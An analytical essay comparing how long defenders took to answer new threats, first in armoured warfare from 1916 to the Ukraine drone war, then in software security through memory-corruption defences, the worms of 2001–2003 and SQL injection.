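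Soviet engineers created the first working active protection system, Drozd, in 1977 and 1978. Its radar responded only to objects moving at between 70 and 700 metres a second, which excluded bullets. The army fitted it to a limited number of tanks in the 1980s. A later Russian system, Arena, weighed more than a tonne and cost about $300,000 per tank. Hard-kill systems also endanger infantry close to the tank, so they conflict with the tactics that had worked in 1973, which relied on nearby infantry. The Israeli Trophy system made its first interception in combat in March 2011, near Gaza, and American and German tanks later received it. In 2025, nearly half a century after Drozd, most of the world's tanks still had no active protection.

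Anti-tank designers had an answer to active protection systems before those systems were common. Russia unveiled the RPG-30 launcher in 2008 and brought it into service in 2012. It fires a small decoy just ahead of the main rocket, so that the protection system reacts to the decoy and has too little time to stop the rocket. Russia unveiled this first answer three years before Trophy's first interception and about 30 years after Drozd.

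### Drones and cages in Ukraine

Russian tanks with metal cages over their turrets appeared in late 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Observers disagreed about whether the cages were meant to stop missiles that dive on to the thin roof armour or bomb-dropping drones, which had destroyed many Armenian vehicles in 2020. The cages did little against American Javelin missiles, which hit the roof with tandem warheads.

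A different threat, the small first-person-view drone, made cages common. Both armies used these drones in large numbers from 2023. A pilot steers the drone into its target using live video from an onboard camera. Many carry the warhead of an RPG-7, so the way they pierce armour is 80 years old, but they are more accurate. For a few hundred dollars, a pilot several kilometres away can hit an open hatch, the engine cover or the back of the turret, and can send another drone if the first one fails.

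A cage can damage the drone or make the warhead go off too far from the armour for its jet to work well, but a pilot can look for gaps in it. By the spring of 2024 some Russian crews had covered whole tanks in metal sheds, which soldiers nicknamed "turtle tanks". These could survive many hits, but the crews could see little and often could not turn the turret. Both sides also used jammers to cut the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2024 drones controlled through a long optical fibre began to appear in numbers. Jammers do not affect them because they do not use a radio link.

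As in earlier cases, the most dependable response was to change how the tanks fought. Crews kept them further back, hid them between missions, and often used them as artillery. By 2025 Russian assaults frequently relied on small groups of infantry, some on motorcycles. These changes saved tanks but made them much less useful in an attack. Anti-armour weapons had gained a great deal against tanks, although mines and artillery also contributed to this. A few years of one war are not enough to show whether the armoured period that Wintringham dated from 1917 is over.

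### The lags side by side

Each lag in the table runs from the first effective use of the threat. In the second column, "anti-armour" means the side trying to stop tanks had to find the answer, and "armour" means the side using them did. An asterisk marks a date that is disputed or depends heavily on what one counts.

| Threat and first effective use | Who had to answer | First answer | Adoption | General use |
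|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, September 1916 | Anti-armour | Field guns, same day | Anti-tank rifle, January 1918: 16 months* | Anti-tank guns, late 1930s: about 20 years* |
| K bullets, by early 1917* | Armour | Better plate, March 1917: a few months | Mark IV tank, June 1917: about half a year | Cambrai, November 1917: under a year |
| Massed armoured divisions, September 1939 | Anti-armour | Strongpoints in depth, June 1940: 9 months* | Specialist Soviet regiments, 1942: about 3 years | Kursk, July 1943: nearly 4 years* |
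| Thicker Soviet armour, June 1941 | Anti-armour | 88 mm guns, within days | 75 mm gun, November 1941: 5 months | 1943: about 2 years |
| Hand-held shaped charges, November 1942 | Armour | Closer infantry support, within months* | Composite armour, mid-1960s: over 20 years | 1980s: about 40 years |
| Guided missiles, October 1973* | Armour | Infantry and artillery with tanks, about a week | Reactive armour, 1982: 9 years | Late 1980s: about 15 years* |
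| Guided missiles, October 1973* | Armour | Active protection, 1978: 5 years | Limited Soviet use, 1980s: about 10 years | Not reached by 2025: over 50 years |
| Reactive armour, June 1982 | Anti-armour | Tandem warheads, by 1987: up to 5 years | 1987: 5 years | 1990s: 10 to 15 years* |
| Active protection, March 2011* | Anti-armour | Decoy rocket, 2008: minus 3 years | 2012: 1 year | Not reached by 2025 |
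| First-person-view drones, 2023* | Armour | Cages, late 2021: minus 1 to 2 years* | Cages and jammers, 2023–24: about a year | No reliable answer by 2025 |

The entry for general use against the tank depends heavily on the definition. It is about two years if the test is the German army of 1918 having field guns in position, 20 if it is most armies having a purpose-built gun, and nearly 27 if it is the ability to defeat massed armour, as at Kursk. In the entry for drones, the cage existed before the attack, and it counts as a first answer only in the weak sense that it sometimes works.

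In most of these cases, anti-tank weapons caught up with new armour faster than armour caught up with new anti-tank weapons. One reason is that a new warhead can be fitted to an old missile, while new protection usually means rebuilding or replacing the tank. The exceptions are the K bullet, which better steel could stop, and the answers that required no new protection.

### Why tactics came first

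The fast answers of 1916, 1941 and 1973 all relied on weapons and troops that the armies already had. German gunners turned field guns on tanks in 1916 and anti-aircraft guns on them in 1941. In 1973 the Israelis already had machine guns, mortars and infantry, and had to bring them forward with the tanks. A commander can order a change like that overnight, and the survivors of one battle can teach it to other units before the next.

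New equipment has to be designed, tested, funded and manufactured, and then soldiers have to learn to use it. War shortens some of these steps, as it did for the German 75 mm gun, but mainly when a design is already well advanced. In peacetime an army may also be unsure that it needs the equipment. Composite armour arrived more than 20 years after the bazooka, and for most of that time the leading armies weren't fighting one another.

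Quick tactical answers have serious drawbacks for as long as armies use them. Guns dug in to wait for tanks can't support the infantry, and infantry protecting tanks are exposed to fire that the crews inside can ignore. Soldiers can also forget tactics. Equipment such as thicker plate was slower to arrive, but it could give some protection even to a crew that had never met the threat before.

### The 1964 study of how armies absorb new weapons

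*Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), the main report by the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, examined the long delay between having a weapon and using it well. The US Army wanted to know how advances in weapons had affected tactics, partly because it was trying to plan for nuclear weapons on the battlefield. The researchers selected 18 major advances, from the Macedonian pike to the atomic bomb, and compared their dates and circumstances, drawing on some 58 papers by historians, retired officers and other specialists.

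The researchers distinguished between the invention of a workable prototype, its adoption by armed forces, and its assimilation into tactics, doctrine and organisation. Assimilation is close to what this report means by general use. Their tests for it were confident use alongside other weapons, consistent success in attack, an ability to cope with countermeasures and a sharp fall in the user's own casualties. The tank did not meet these tests in 1916, but the German panzer division of the early Second World War did, some 23 years later.

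The report's summary gives a lag of 15 to 20 years between invention and adoption. It attributes the lag to wartime stocks that armies had to use up, tight budgets, and senior officers who trusted the weapons of their youth. Armies also had few chances to test new ideas. A French officer commissioned at 21 in 1872 would have been 63 before he faced a European enemy in 1914. The figure is uncertain because the report's conclusions define it differently, as the time from the end of a major war to the appearance of the next group of new weapons. Neither definition fits the tank, which Britain developed and put into battle during a single war.

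The second lag, from adoption to assimilation, was about 20 years. The researchers found that it had barely changed in a century, even though the time from an idea to a usable weapon had been shrinking. Assimilation took longer if an army lacked imaginative and knowledgeable leaders, good coordination of the country's economic, scientific and military resources, or the chance to learn from battle. Interwar Germany was strong in the first two, and its armoured forces learned from the Polish campaign before they attacked France.

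Guided anti-tank missiles provide a later test of the study's figure, because they had not yet proved effective when the study was published. About 18 years passed between the French SS-10 in the mid-1950s and the Egyptian success of 1973, which is close to that figure. Active protection fits the figure badly, with four decades between its adoption by the Soviet army and any prospect of general use.

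The study's staff worked to a deadline of a few months and did not consider the result definitive. They largely left out Russian experience, a serious omission in a history of armour. They conceded that it is easier to tell that an army has assimilated a weapon than to tell when it did. Most importantly, they measured how long armies took to master their own weapons, whereas the lags in the table measure how long it took to answer someone else's. The two are connected because an attacker that is slow to assimilate a weapon gives the defender time. Britain and France had more than 20 years between Flers and Sedan to prepare for massed tanks, and they used much of it to build guns without working out how to deploy them against a breakthrough.

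### Dupuy's case for assimilation over invention

Trevor Dupuy, the US Army colonel who directed the 1964 study, developed its argument in *The Evolution of Weapons and Warfare* (1980). In the passages that The Dupuy Institute quotes, he argued that fitting a new weapon, however deadly, into a workable system of tactics and organisation matters much more than inventing or adopting it. The only possible exception he found was strategic nuclear weapons. The 1964 report's conclusions include almost the same sentence, so the book does not independently confirm the earlier finding.

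Dupuy's main evidence was that daily casualty rates in battle had generally fallen since 1600 while weapons became far more deadly. He attributed this to soldiers adapting, above all by spreading out. In an example from the 1964 report, 21.3 of every thousand Union soldiers died in action each year in the American Civil War, compared with 12.0 of every thousand American soldiers in the First World War, when weapons were much deadlier. He also named six systems in which weapons and tactics matched so well that armies won decisively with few losses, including those of Alexander the Great, Napoleon and the Germans of 1940.

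The argument is somewhat circular, because Dupuy recognised a good match between weapons and tactics partly by its results, namely decisive victories and low casualties. A fairer test is whether armies with similar equipment did very differently depending on how they used it. The history of armour has two strong cases of this. French anti-tank guns achieved more in June 1940 than in May because Weygand had rearranged them, and Israeli tanks that had failed on 8 October 1973 succeeded a week later against the same missiles.

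Other cases go against Dupuy. The 37 mm gun could not pierce the front of a KV tank however the Germans deployed it, and by 1943 they had replaced most of these guns. Infantry escorts could keep a man with a bazooka away from a tank, but they offered little help against a missile fired from three kilometres away unless someone could find the operator. Woodford reports that Dupuy did accept that new technology could bring a temporary advantage, but thought that opponents usually overcame it by adjusting their tactics, often while adopting similar technology themselves. That describes the war of 1939 to 1943 well, but so far it describes the drone war in Ukraine less well. Both armies there have the same drones and have changed their tactics, yet tanks on both sides remain in danger whenever they approach the front.

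## Are the cycles regular enough to forecast?

Events can recur at intervals too irregular to forecast, as earthquakes do. Forecasting when defence will catch up would require past intervals similar enough to give a range of dates that a planner could act on. Wintringham's long periods fall far short of this. The shorter lags between tanks and anti-tank weapons come closer, but still give a very wide range.

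### Wintringham's periods as a timetable

Four of Wintringham's six periods have both a beginning and an end. They lasted 856, 396, 572 and 571 years, an average of 599. If the armoured period that began in 1917 lasts for the average time, it will end in 2516. That date is less reliable the more the lengths vary, and their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 190 years.

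A 95 percent prediction interval turns these figures into a range that should contain the next length 95 times out of 100, as long as all the lengths come independently from the same bell-shaped distribution. For *n* past lengths, the formula is

average ± *t* × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/*n*).

The multiplier *t* allows for the small number of cases. It is 3.182 for four cases and would be about 1.96 for several hundred. The 1/*n* allows for error in the average itself. For Wintringham's periods, the result is

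599 ± 3.182 × 190.4 × √1.25 = 599 ± 677 years.

The present armoured period should therefore end between 1838, which is 79 years before it began, and about the year 3193.

The impossible early date appears because a bell curve allows negative lengths. Using the logarithms of the lengths avoids this problem and gives a range of 188 to 1,768 years, which would end the period between 2105 and 3685. The period could easily be over already under the first calculation, but this is very unlikely under the second. Four cases are too few to show which calculation is better.

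Other reasonable choices change the result too. Since the present period is an armoured one, perhaps only the two earlier armoured periods are good precedents, but they average 714 years with a margin of error of about 3,100 years. Replacing Crécy with Marignano, the 1515 battle with which Oman closed his history of medieval warfare, changes the last two completed periods from 572 and 571 years to 741 and 402, and increases the margin of error from 677 years to about 837. The near-equality of those two periods is the scheme's strongest sign of regularity, and it depends on the choice of one battle. The average stays at 599 years because it depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of periods.

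Wintringham also chose all his boundaries with hindsight. Nobody at Crécy could have known that an age was ending, and knights went on fighting in armour for generations. A historian can make the periods look more or less regular by choosing different boundaries from among hundreds of battles. Even the alternation is weak evidence of a cycle, because Wintringham recognised only two kinds of period, and two armoured periods in a row would count as one.

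### The forecast that the age of armour ended in 1973

A forecast is a fairer test. In 1984 Nafshi reported the view of "many military commentators" that the 1973 Arab–Israeli war had signalled the end of the third armoured period. They expected firepower and mobility to matter more than protection in the unarmoured period that would follow. Nafshi was more cautious. He thought the armoured period might be ending, but he wanted the tank to remain the decisive weapon, with specialised weapons taking over the extra jobs armies kept giving it. He also doubted that precision-guided weapons had added a new dimension to ground warfare, and he thought munitions that could quickly close a whole area to vehicles were more novel.

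Later wars contradicted the commentators. In 1991 an American-led coalition used its armour to rout the Iraqi army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. In 2003 American tanks drove into the centre of Baghdad less than three weeks after the invasion began. Iraq was a much weaker opponent, so these victories don't show what would have happened between equals. Hezbollah was better prepared for tanks in Lebanon in 2006 and hit dozens of Israel's with guided missiles. Israel responded by giving its tanks better protection and kept them at the centre of its ground forces.

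Historians may yet decide, because of the drone war in Ukraine, that the armoured period ended in the 2020s. The commentators' forecast would then have been about 50 years early, for a period that had lasted only 56 years by 1973. Or historians might choose 1973, as Wintringham chose Crécy even though heavy cavalry fought on long afterwards. The forecast is compatible with either date because it set no deadline and named no result that would prove it wrong. Either way, it was bad advice for an army making decisions in 1984, because an army that had scrapped its tanks would have had none in 1991.

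Nafshi knew how hard it is to recognise when a weapon loses its dominance. As a warning, he cites the British army of 1936, which knew that Germany was planning many new armoured and mobile divisions. By his account, it doubled the budget of its tank corps and tripled that of its cavalry, partly so that each officer could have a second horse when the first was killed. Unlike the British, who relied on an old weapon for too long, the commentators of the 1970s gave up on one too soon.

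### The spread of the shorter lags

The record of tanks and anti-tank weapons contains ten lags between the first effective use of a threat and the adoption of an answer. They range from five months, for the German 75 mm gun, to more than 20 years, for composite armour. The table shows the same test applied to these lags, with "more than 20 years" counted as 20.

| Lags to adoption | Cases | Average | Standard deviation | 95% range for the next lag |
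|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 5.1 years | 6.3 years | −10 to 20 years |
| Anti-armour had to answer | 5 | 2.2 years | 1.9 years | −4 to 8 years |
| Armour had to answer | 5 | 8.1 years | 8.0 years | −16 to 32 years |

A negative lag is possible, because an army can adopt a counter before the threat proves itself in battle, but none of the ten cases had one. The calculation with logarithms, which excludes negative lags, gives a range for all ten of about five weeks to 59 years, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

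The upper limit of eight years for anti-armour weapons is more useful. It fits the explanation that a new warhead or gun is easier to introduce than a new tank. But it comes from only five cases, and anyone who splits ten cases into groups after seeing the results can usually find a split that looks informative. The cases are also not fully independent, since reactive armour and active protection, for example, were both answers to the same guided missiles.

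Whether an army was fighting a major war seems to matter as much as which side it was on. All five adoptions by armies fighting a major war took three years or less. Four of the other five took at least five years. The exception was the Russian decoy rocket, which designers had ready before active protection first stopped a missile in combat. The lags were short in both world wars, long during the Cold War and short again in Ukraine, rather than getting steadily shorter as Fuller's belief in accelerating change would suggest.

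The lag before an answer comes into general use is even harder to forecast, because in three of the ten cases most of those at risk still had no good answer by 2025. Averaging only the seven completed cases would make catching up look faster than it has been, because it would leave out active protection, which has already been spreading for longer than any of those seven answers took to reach general use.

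### Could anyone tell which side had the advantage?

Forecasting when the advantage will shift between offence and defence requires knowing which has it now. *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), by the American political scientist Jack Levy, surveyed what historians had written about the years from 1495 to 1945. Even though the historians knew how the wars had turned out, their work left it uncertain for much of that period whether military technology favoured the offence or the defence. They disagreed partly because they meant different things by an advantage, such as the ease of conquering territory, the features of particular weapons or the benefit of striking first.

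People at the time had less evidence, and Levy found that they misjudged the two most important cases of the twentieth century. Before 1914 most European soldiers and statesmen expected attackers to win quickly, but the war became a deadlock in the trenches. In the 1930s many expected defence to be strong again, but in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks.

One reason for such mistakes, according to Fearon (1997) in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, is that leaders tend to assume the next war will resemble the last several. This works well while warfare is stable. Eighteenth-century princes, for example, expected sieges and fought almost nothing else. The assumption fails when warfare changes, which is when a correct forecast would be most useful.

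In 1998 the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann replied to doubts like Levy's by formally defining the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost of taking territory to the defender's cost of holding it. If a country spends $10 billion on its defences and a neighbour would need to spend $30 billion to break through, the ratio is 3 to 1. If a new missile raises the attacker's cost to $40 billion, the ratio becomes 4 to 1 and the balance has moved towards defence. With this definition, nobody has to decide whether a missile or a tank is "really" a defensive weapon, a question that had caused much argument.

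Their definition assumes that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and it applies to a particular pair of countries. Fearon, discussing an early version of their work, says they gave up the idea of a single balance for the whole international system. This clears up much of the confusion Levy found. It also makes a general cycle less plausible, since the balance between France and Germany could move in the opposite direction from the balance between two other countries. Analysts can estimate the ratio for today's weapons, but an estimate for 2045 would require knowing what weapons both sides will have by then and how well they will use them.

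If we assume that every army uses its weapons as well as possible, Germany's success in 1940 may not show that tanks favoured attackers. Many analysts thought that defence had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, when both alliances had thousands of tanks. Fearon argues that the same may have been true in the 1930s if every army had used its tanks as well as possible. Germany's early lead would then have been a change in the balance of power, because Germany learned to use tanks before other countries did. On this view, the lag of nearly four years between the invasion of Poland and Kursk was mostly the time Germany's opponents took to learn.

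Fearon prefers to judge the balance by how wars were fought. Short wars with decisive battles and large transfers of territory suggest that offence had the advantage, and long wars of attrition suggest that defence did. By this standard, defence was stronger from 1648 to 1789 and offence from 1815 to 1914, though most of the historians in Levy's survey would not have described the nineteenth century that way. Because wars between states are rare, the method needs spans of about 50 years, so it would miss a lead that lasted for five. It is also of little help in predicting who will win because, as Levy pointed out, it would be circular to infer an offensive advantage from attackers' victories and then use that advantage to predict their victories.

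### Steady progress in weapons does not show who leads

The best evidence for regularity comes from Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, who studied weapons that fire directly at a visible target, from medieval bowmen to modern tanks. He found that one curve describes the growth in their performance from 1300 to 2015 (Kott 2020, *Toward universal laws of technology evolution*). Performance is measured mainly by the kinetic energy a weapon system can direct at its target in a given time, relative to the system's total mass. This ratio doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and has doubled about every 15 years since (Kott 2019, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*).

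A planner could reasonably use such a trend to estimate how powerful a gun might be in 30 years. But the curve includes both tanks and anti-tank guns, and this makes it useless for predicting which will have the upper hand. Suppose that both double in performance every 15 years:

tank = *a* × 2^(years/15), anti-tank gun = *b* × 2^(years/15).

Dividing one by the other leaves *a*/*b*. The growth cancels out, so the lead depends entirely on how far each weapon is above or below the curve. Kott says there is "a fair amount of scatter" around the curve, and the curve doesn't explain it. A gun five years ahead of the trend scores 26 percent above it, which could be enough to beat a tank exactly on the trend.

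If the two sides improved at different rates, the trends could in principle show when one would overtake the other. That would require measuring both in the same units, for example by comparing the thickness of steel that a shell can pierce with the thickness of steel that would protect as well as a tank's armour. Kott's measure does not include armour. It also provides little information about shaped charges, which let a slow rocket or a small drone destroy a tank that ranks far higher on any scale of kinetic energy.

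Kott treats changes of lead as a normal part of the trend. A technology typically starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off, and a new one takes over. Firearms overtook longbows and crossbows, for example, and rifles later overtook smoothbore muskets. Kott argues that the long curve would flatten without these upheavals. A forecaster who knew the whole curve would expect more of them, but would not know when the next one would come or whom it would help. Kott also concedes, in Defense One's *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050* (2019), that his model cannot anticipate advances in fields such as materials or directed energy that might change the trend.

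Part of the smoothness comes from the way he and his colleagues built their measures. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, began with more than 120 infantry weapons and found no regular trend in the energy of their projectiles. They then looked for a combination of velocity, range, projectile mass and rate of fire that would rise regularly. The importance of each variable depended on the shape of curve they assumed, with the exponent for rate of fire ranging from 0.02 to 0.92. But when they fitted their curves using only weapons known in 1800 or 1900, the curves still matched later weapons fairly well. They forecast that the best infantry weapon of 2050 will score about six times as high as the best of 2019, but warn that the score is not a full measure of performance. The score also doesn't predict whether the body armour of 2050 will stop that weapon's bullets.

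A study of a very different conflict shows how regular events can come from an unpredictable contest. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, examined days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. The gaps between these days tended to shrink according to a simple rule,

*n*th gap = first gap × *n*^(−*b*),

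and in Afghanistan the researchers could estimate *b* from the length of the first gap. If 100 days separated the first two fatal days in a province, *b* would be about 0.57. The second gap would then be about 67 days and the tenth about 27. The rule gave fairly good predictions for three Afghan provinces, sometimes years ahead.

Johnson and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the insurgents' lead over the army goes up or down by one step with each toss of a coin. After *n* tosses the typical size of the lead is about √*n*, which gives a *b* of 0.5, close to the middle of the values they found. But the model cannot predict which side will be ahead, because each side mostly leads in about half the runs. Long spells of dominance are common in such a process. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 35 percent chance that one of the two players never falls behind. So a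 long period in which one kind of weapon dominates may need no special explanation, and its length may not help predict the length of the next. The rule for fatal days also holds only while the conflict keeps its basic character. In Iraq the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time that the United States sent extra troops in 2007.

Kott also argues that it is possible to forecast what weapons will exist. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about 2020 from books and reports of the 1990s. One was that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. Ten senior army scientists judged how far each prediction had come true, and their ratings averaged 76 percent. Predictions about information technology, including cyber warfare, scored 87 percent, compared with 65 percent for physical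 technology such as weapons, vehicles and protection.

These results are impressive for forecasts made 20 years or more ahead, but they show only whether a technology existed by 2020. A system counted if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out whether armies had bought it in quantity or proved it in battle, because they thought technology and military politics needed separate forecasts. Their success rate therefore applies to first answers at most. They also cite an earlier study in which Fye and colleagues tested predicted dates. Fye and colleagues counted a ten-year forecast as correct if the event happened within three years of the stated date, and they widened the margin in proportion for longer forecasts. Only 14 percent of the forecasts that looked 11 years or more ahead were correct.

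## How long did software defenders take to answer earlier kinds of attack?

Software defenders faced new kinds of attack long before AI agents existed, and a software release is often easier to date than the arrival of a gun at the front. Three cases can be compared with the tank: attacks that corrupt a program's memory, the internet worms of 2001 to 2003, and SQL injection, in which an attacker sends their own commands to a website's database through the site's input boxes.

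### Stack overflows and the first defences

In the programming languages C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that data fits the space set aside for it. If a program reserves 64 characters for a user's name and never checks the length, a name of 100 characters will spill into neighbouring memory. In the part of memory known as the stack, the spill can overwrite a return address, which is the location where the program continues after finishing its current task. An attacker can use this to redirect the program. In the classic version of the attack, the overlong input also contains the attacker's own instructions, and the new return address points to them.

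The Morris worm exploited a flaw of this kind in 1988, but few attackers used the technique until the hacker magazine Phrack printed a practical guide, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit". Phrack's *Introduction* (1996) dates the issue to 8 November 1996. Cowan, the computer scientist behind one of the first defences, dates the guide to August in the retrospective *StackGuard* and recalls that attacks became rampant after it appeared. November 1996 is the better starting date for measuring lags because the technique became a common threat then. Starting from the Morris worm would add eight years to each lag.

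Two answers came within 13 months. In 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer released a change to Linux that stopped the processor from running instructions stored on the stack. Attackers could get around it by storing their instructions in the heap, another part of memory, where the processor would still run them. The second answer came on 18 December, when *StackGuard* (Cowan, 1997) announced a tool that puts a check value, called a "canary", between the reserved space and the return address. An overflow has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, so the program checks the canary before using the address and shuts down if the canary has changed.

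An intern wrote the StackGuard prototype in a few days, in fewer than 100 lines of code, and software makers only had to recompile their programs to use it. Mainstream adoption still took until 2003, when Microsoft added the same defence, known as a canary, to its own compiler, apparently without copying StackGuard. By Cowan's account, the makers of free software such as Linux took several more years. *Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (Nyman, 2019) describes canaries as in use in all major operating systems.

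Attackers moved faster. In 1999 someone using the name Emsi showed how to leave the canary intact and corrupt a different value beside it. Cowan's team responded with a canary that also depended on the correct return address. Many attackers left the stack alone and looked for heap overflows or other mistakes that a canary does not detect.

### Code reuse and the attempts to stop it

Non-executable memory extends Solar Designer's idea beyond the stack. The processor does not run instructions from any area meant for data, including those an attacker has inserted. Ordinary PC processors of the 1990s could not enforce this rule properly. AMD and Intel added the necessary feature to their chips, and Microsoft (2004) announced support for it in Windows XP Service Pack 2. Many users had to buy a new computer to get the full protection, much as armies had needed new tanks to get composite armour.

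The weakness of the ban on running data had been public since 1997. In a code-reuse attack, the corrupted return address sends the program to some of its own code, or to a standard library it has loaded, when the programmer never meant that code to run. The ban does not stop this, because the attacker needs no new instructions and everything the processor runs is genuine code. Researchers later showed that attackers could chain together short fragments of existing code to carry out almost any task.

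Address randomisation places the parts of a program at unpredictable locations, which makes the useful code harder to find. PaX, a security project for Linux, introduced it in 2001, and Windows Vista brought it to most new PCs from 2007. Cowan credits Service Pack 2 with randomisation, but Microsoft's announcement lists only non-executable memory. The two defences work much better together. An attacker who faces only randomisation can fill memory with copies of the smuggled instructions and hit one by luck. If memory is non-executable but not randomised, the attacker knows exactly where to find code to reuse.

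Randomisation fails if the attacker can discover or guess the locations. If a library can sit in any of 65,536 positions, an attacker who can keep trying will find it after about 33,000 attempts on average. Newer machines have far too many positions for this, but a flaw that reveals a single address may reveal where much of the program is. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, lists six exploits that used leaked addresses to defeat both defences, in software that included Firefox, Internet Explorer and Adobe Flash. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert note in a later survey, also called *SoK* for short, that researchers took more than a decade to show that randomisation alone could not stop code reuse.

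With control-flow integrity, before a program jumps to an address it has looked up in memory, it checks that its design allows that destination. If a piece of code should return to only three places, an attempt to send it to a fourth stops the program. The check does not depend on a secret. *Control-Flow Integrity*, by Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, proposed the method in February 2005 and argued that it was practical for existing software. According to *Control-flow integrity*, a history of the technique on the security site isopenbsdsecu.re, Windows included a version in 2015. Android applied it to some programs from 2017 and to the core of the operating system from 2019.

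The version in Windows was looser than the 2005 design. It checked that certain jumps landed at the start of a legitimate function, but not that it was the right function, and it did not check return addresses. Even a strict version doesn't stop attacks that leave the program's path unchanged. For example, many programs store a value that records whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who changes that value from "no" to "yes" gains an administrator's powers while the program follows a normal path.

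Defenders knew how to stop these attacks at their source, by checking every use of memory, but the checks slowed programs down. One early tool for C programs made them between 3 and 30 times slower, according to Cowan. A later one slowed them by an average of 67 percent. Szekeres and colleagues found that defences rarely came into wide use if they slowed programs by more than about 10 percent. Software makers therefore chose mitigations that ran faster, but attackers could bypass each of them.

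### Memory-safe languages

Memory-safe languages such as Java and Python check memory accesses automatically and have been available since the 1990s. Cowan expected memory attacks to continue until programmers adopted such languages. But they give programmers too little control over the machine to write many parts of an operating system, and Szekeres and colleagues thought it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of existing C and C++.

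Rust, which reached its first stable version in 2015, removed the first of these obstacles. Its compiler does most of the checking before the program runs, so the program can be about as fast as one written in C++. The Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* dates Rust's introduction in Android to version 12, released in 2021.

Google avoided the second obstacle by leaving most of the old code alone. Its *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that a whole system quickly becomes safer when developers write new code in safe languages. Recent code has the most undiscovered flaws, because people have had longer to find and fix the mistakes in older code. A company that stops adding unsafe code can therefore cut the number of flaws long before it has replaced its old code.

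Android's record supports this. ThreatDown, a security company's blog, reports from Google's data that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 percent over six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the latest figures, from November 2025, which put the share below 20 percent for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

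Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, which they fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. One case is too few for a precise ratio, and people have had longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code contained 50 more such flaws, its rate would be only about 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

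Rust also saved the developers work. They reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones and spent 25 percent less time reviewing Rust code. Earlier defences had slowed programs down or made extra work for software makers. By 2025 Google's own programmers were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to Android.

Rust does not prevent every memory flaw. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", which the compiler cannot fully check. Rust's standard library, which other programs rely on, also contains a good deal of unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reported that a Microsoft laboratory had used an AI scanner to find several memory-safety flaws there. Some could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust. Older mitigations remain useful in such cases. On devices with Android's hardened memory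 allocator, for example, attackers could not have exploited the flaw that Google found in its Rust code.

Android is also a favourable case, because one company can decide how programmers write most of the new code. Much other important software is still in C and C++, so memory-safe languages are not yet in general use among the systems at risk.

### The worms of 2001 to 2003

Worms exploited memory corruption on a much larger scale. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001. Slammer infected roughly 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes on 25 January 2003. Blaster infected large numbers of home and office PCs in August 2003.

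Microsoft released patches about a month before Code Red, six months before Slammer and almost four weeks before Blaster. Many owners had not installed them, as also happened later with WannaCry. Nobody could organise a response within Slammer's ten minutes, so an effective defence had to be running already, including on the computers of people who had never thought about security.

The first answer to worms like Code Red came three months after it, in October 2001, when Microsoft released Windows XP with a firewall. The firewall could reject connections the computer had not asked for, which is how these worms arrived. But it was normally off and most people did not know it was there, so it protected very few of those at risk. In January 2002, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features.

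The larger response was Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. Bekker (2004), in *Windows XP SP2 Released to Manufacturing*, reports that it took nearly two years to develop. Microsoft had planned to deliver it in 2003, but decided that autumn, soon after Blaster, to add much more security. It finished on 6 August 2004, three years after Code Red and just under one year after Blaster. The update turned the firewall on by default, added support for non-executable memory and made it easier to see whether a computer's protection was working.

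Distribution was fast by the standards of the time. The update began reaching ordinary users' computers automatically on 16 August, according to UC Davis' *Microsoft Releases XP/SP2* (2004). Microsoft forecast that it would reach about 100 million PCs this way within two months. Organisations were more cautious, because an update this large might stop other programs from working. Bowser (2004), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended in *Microsoft releases SP2 for Windows XP* that administrators test it before installing it widely.

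Major worms became less frequent after 2004, although Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Service Pack 2 only partly explains the decline. More homes also had routers that blocked unrequested connections, and criminals increasingly preferred quiet programs that made money to worms that drew attention.

### SQL injection

Most websites keep their information in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. When a visitor to a library's website searches for an author, the site sends a command to find all books by that person. A careless programmer may build the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types something that the database interprets as part of the command, the search may return the private records of every library member.

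The remedy is a prepared statement. The website first sends the command with a blank where the author's name will go, and the database works out what the command means. The website then sends the name, but the command's meaning is already fixed, so the database can only look for an author with that name, however strange it is. A blank cannot stand for some parts of a command, such as the name of a table, but programmers can restrict those parts to a fixed list of choices.

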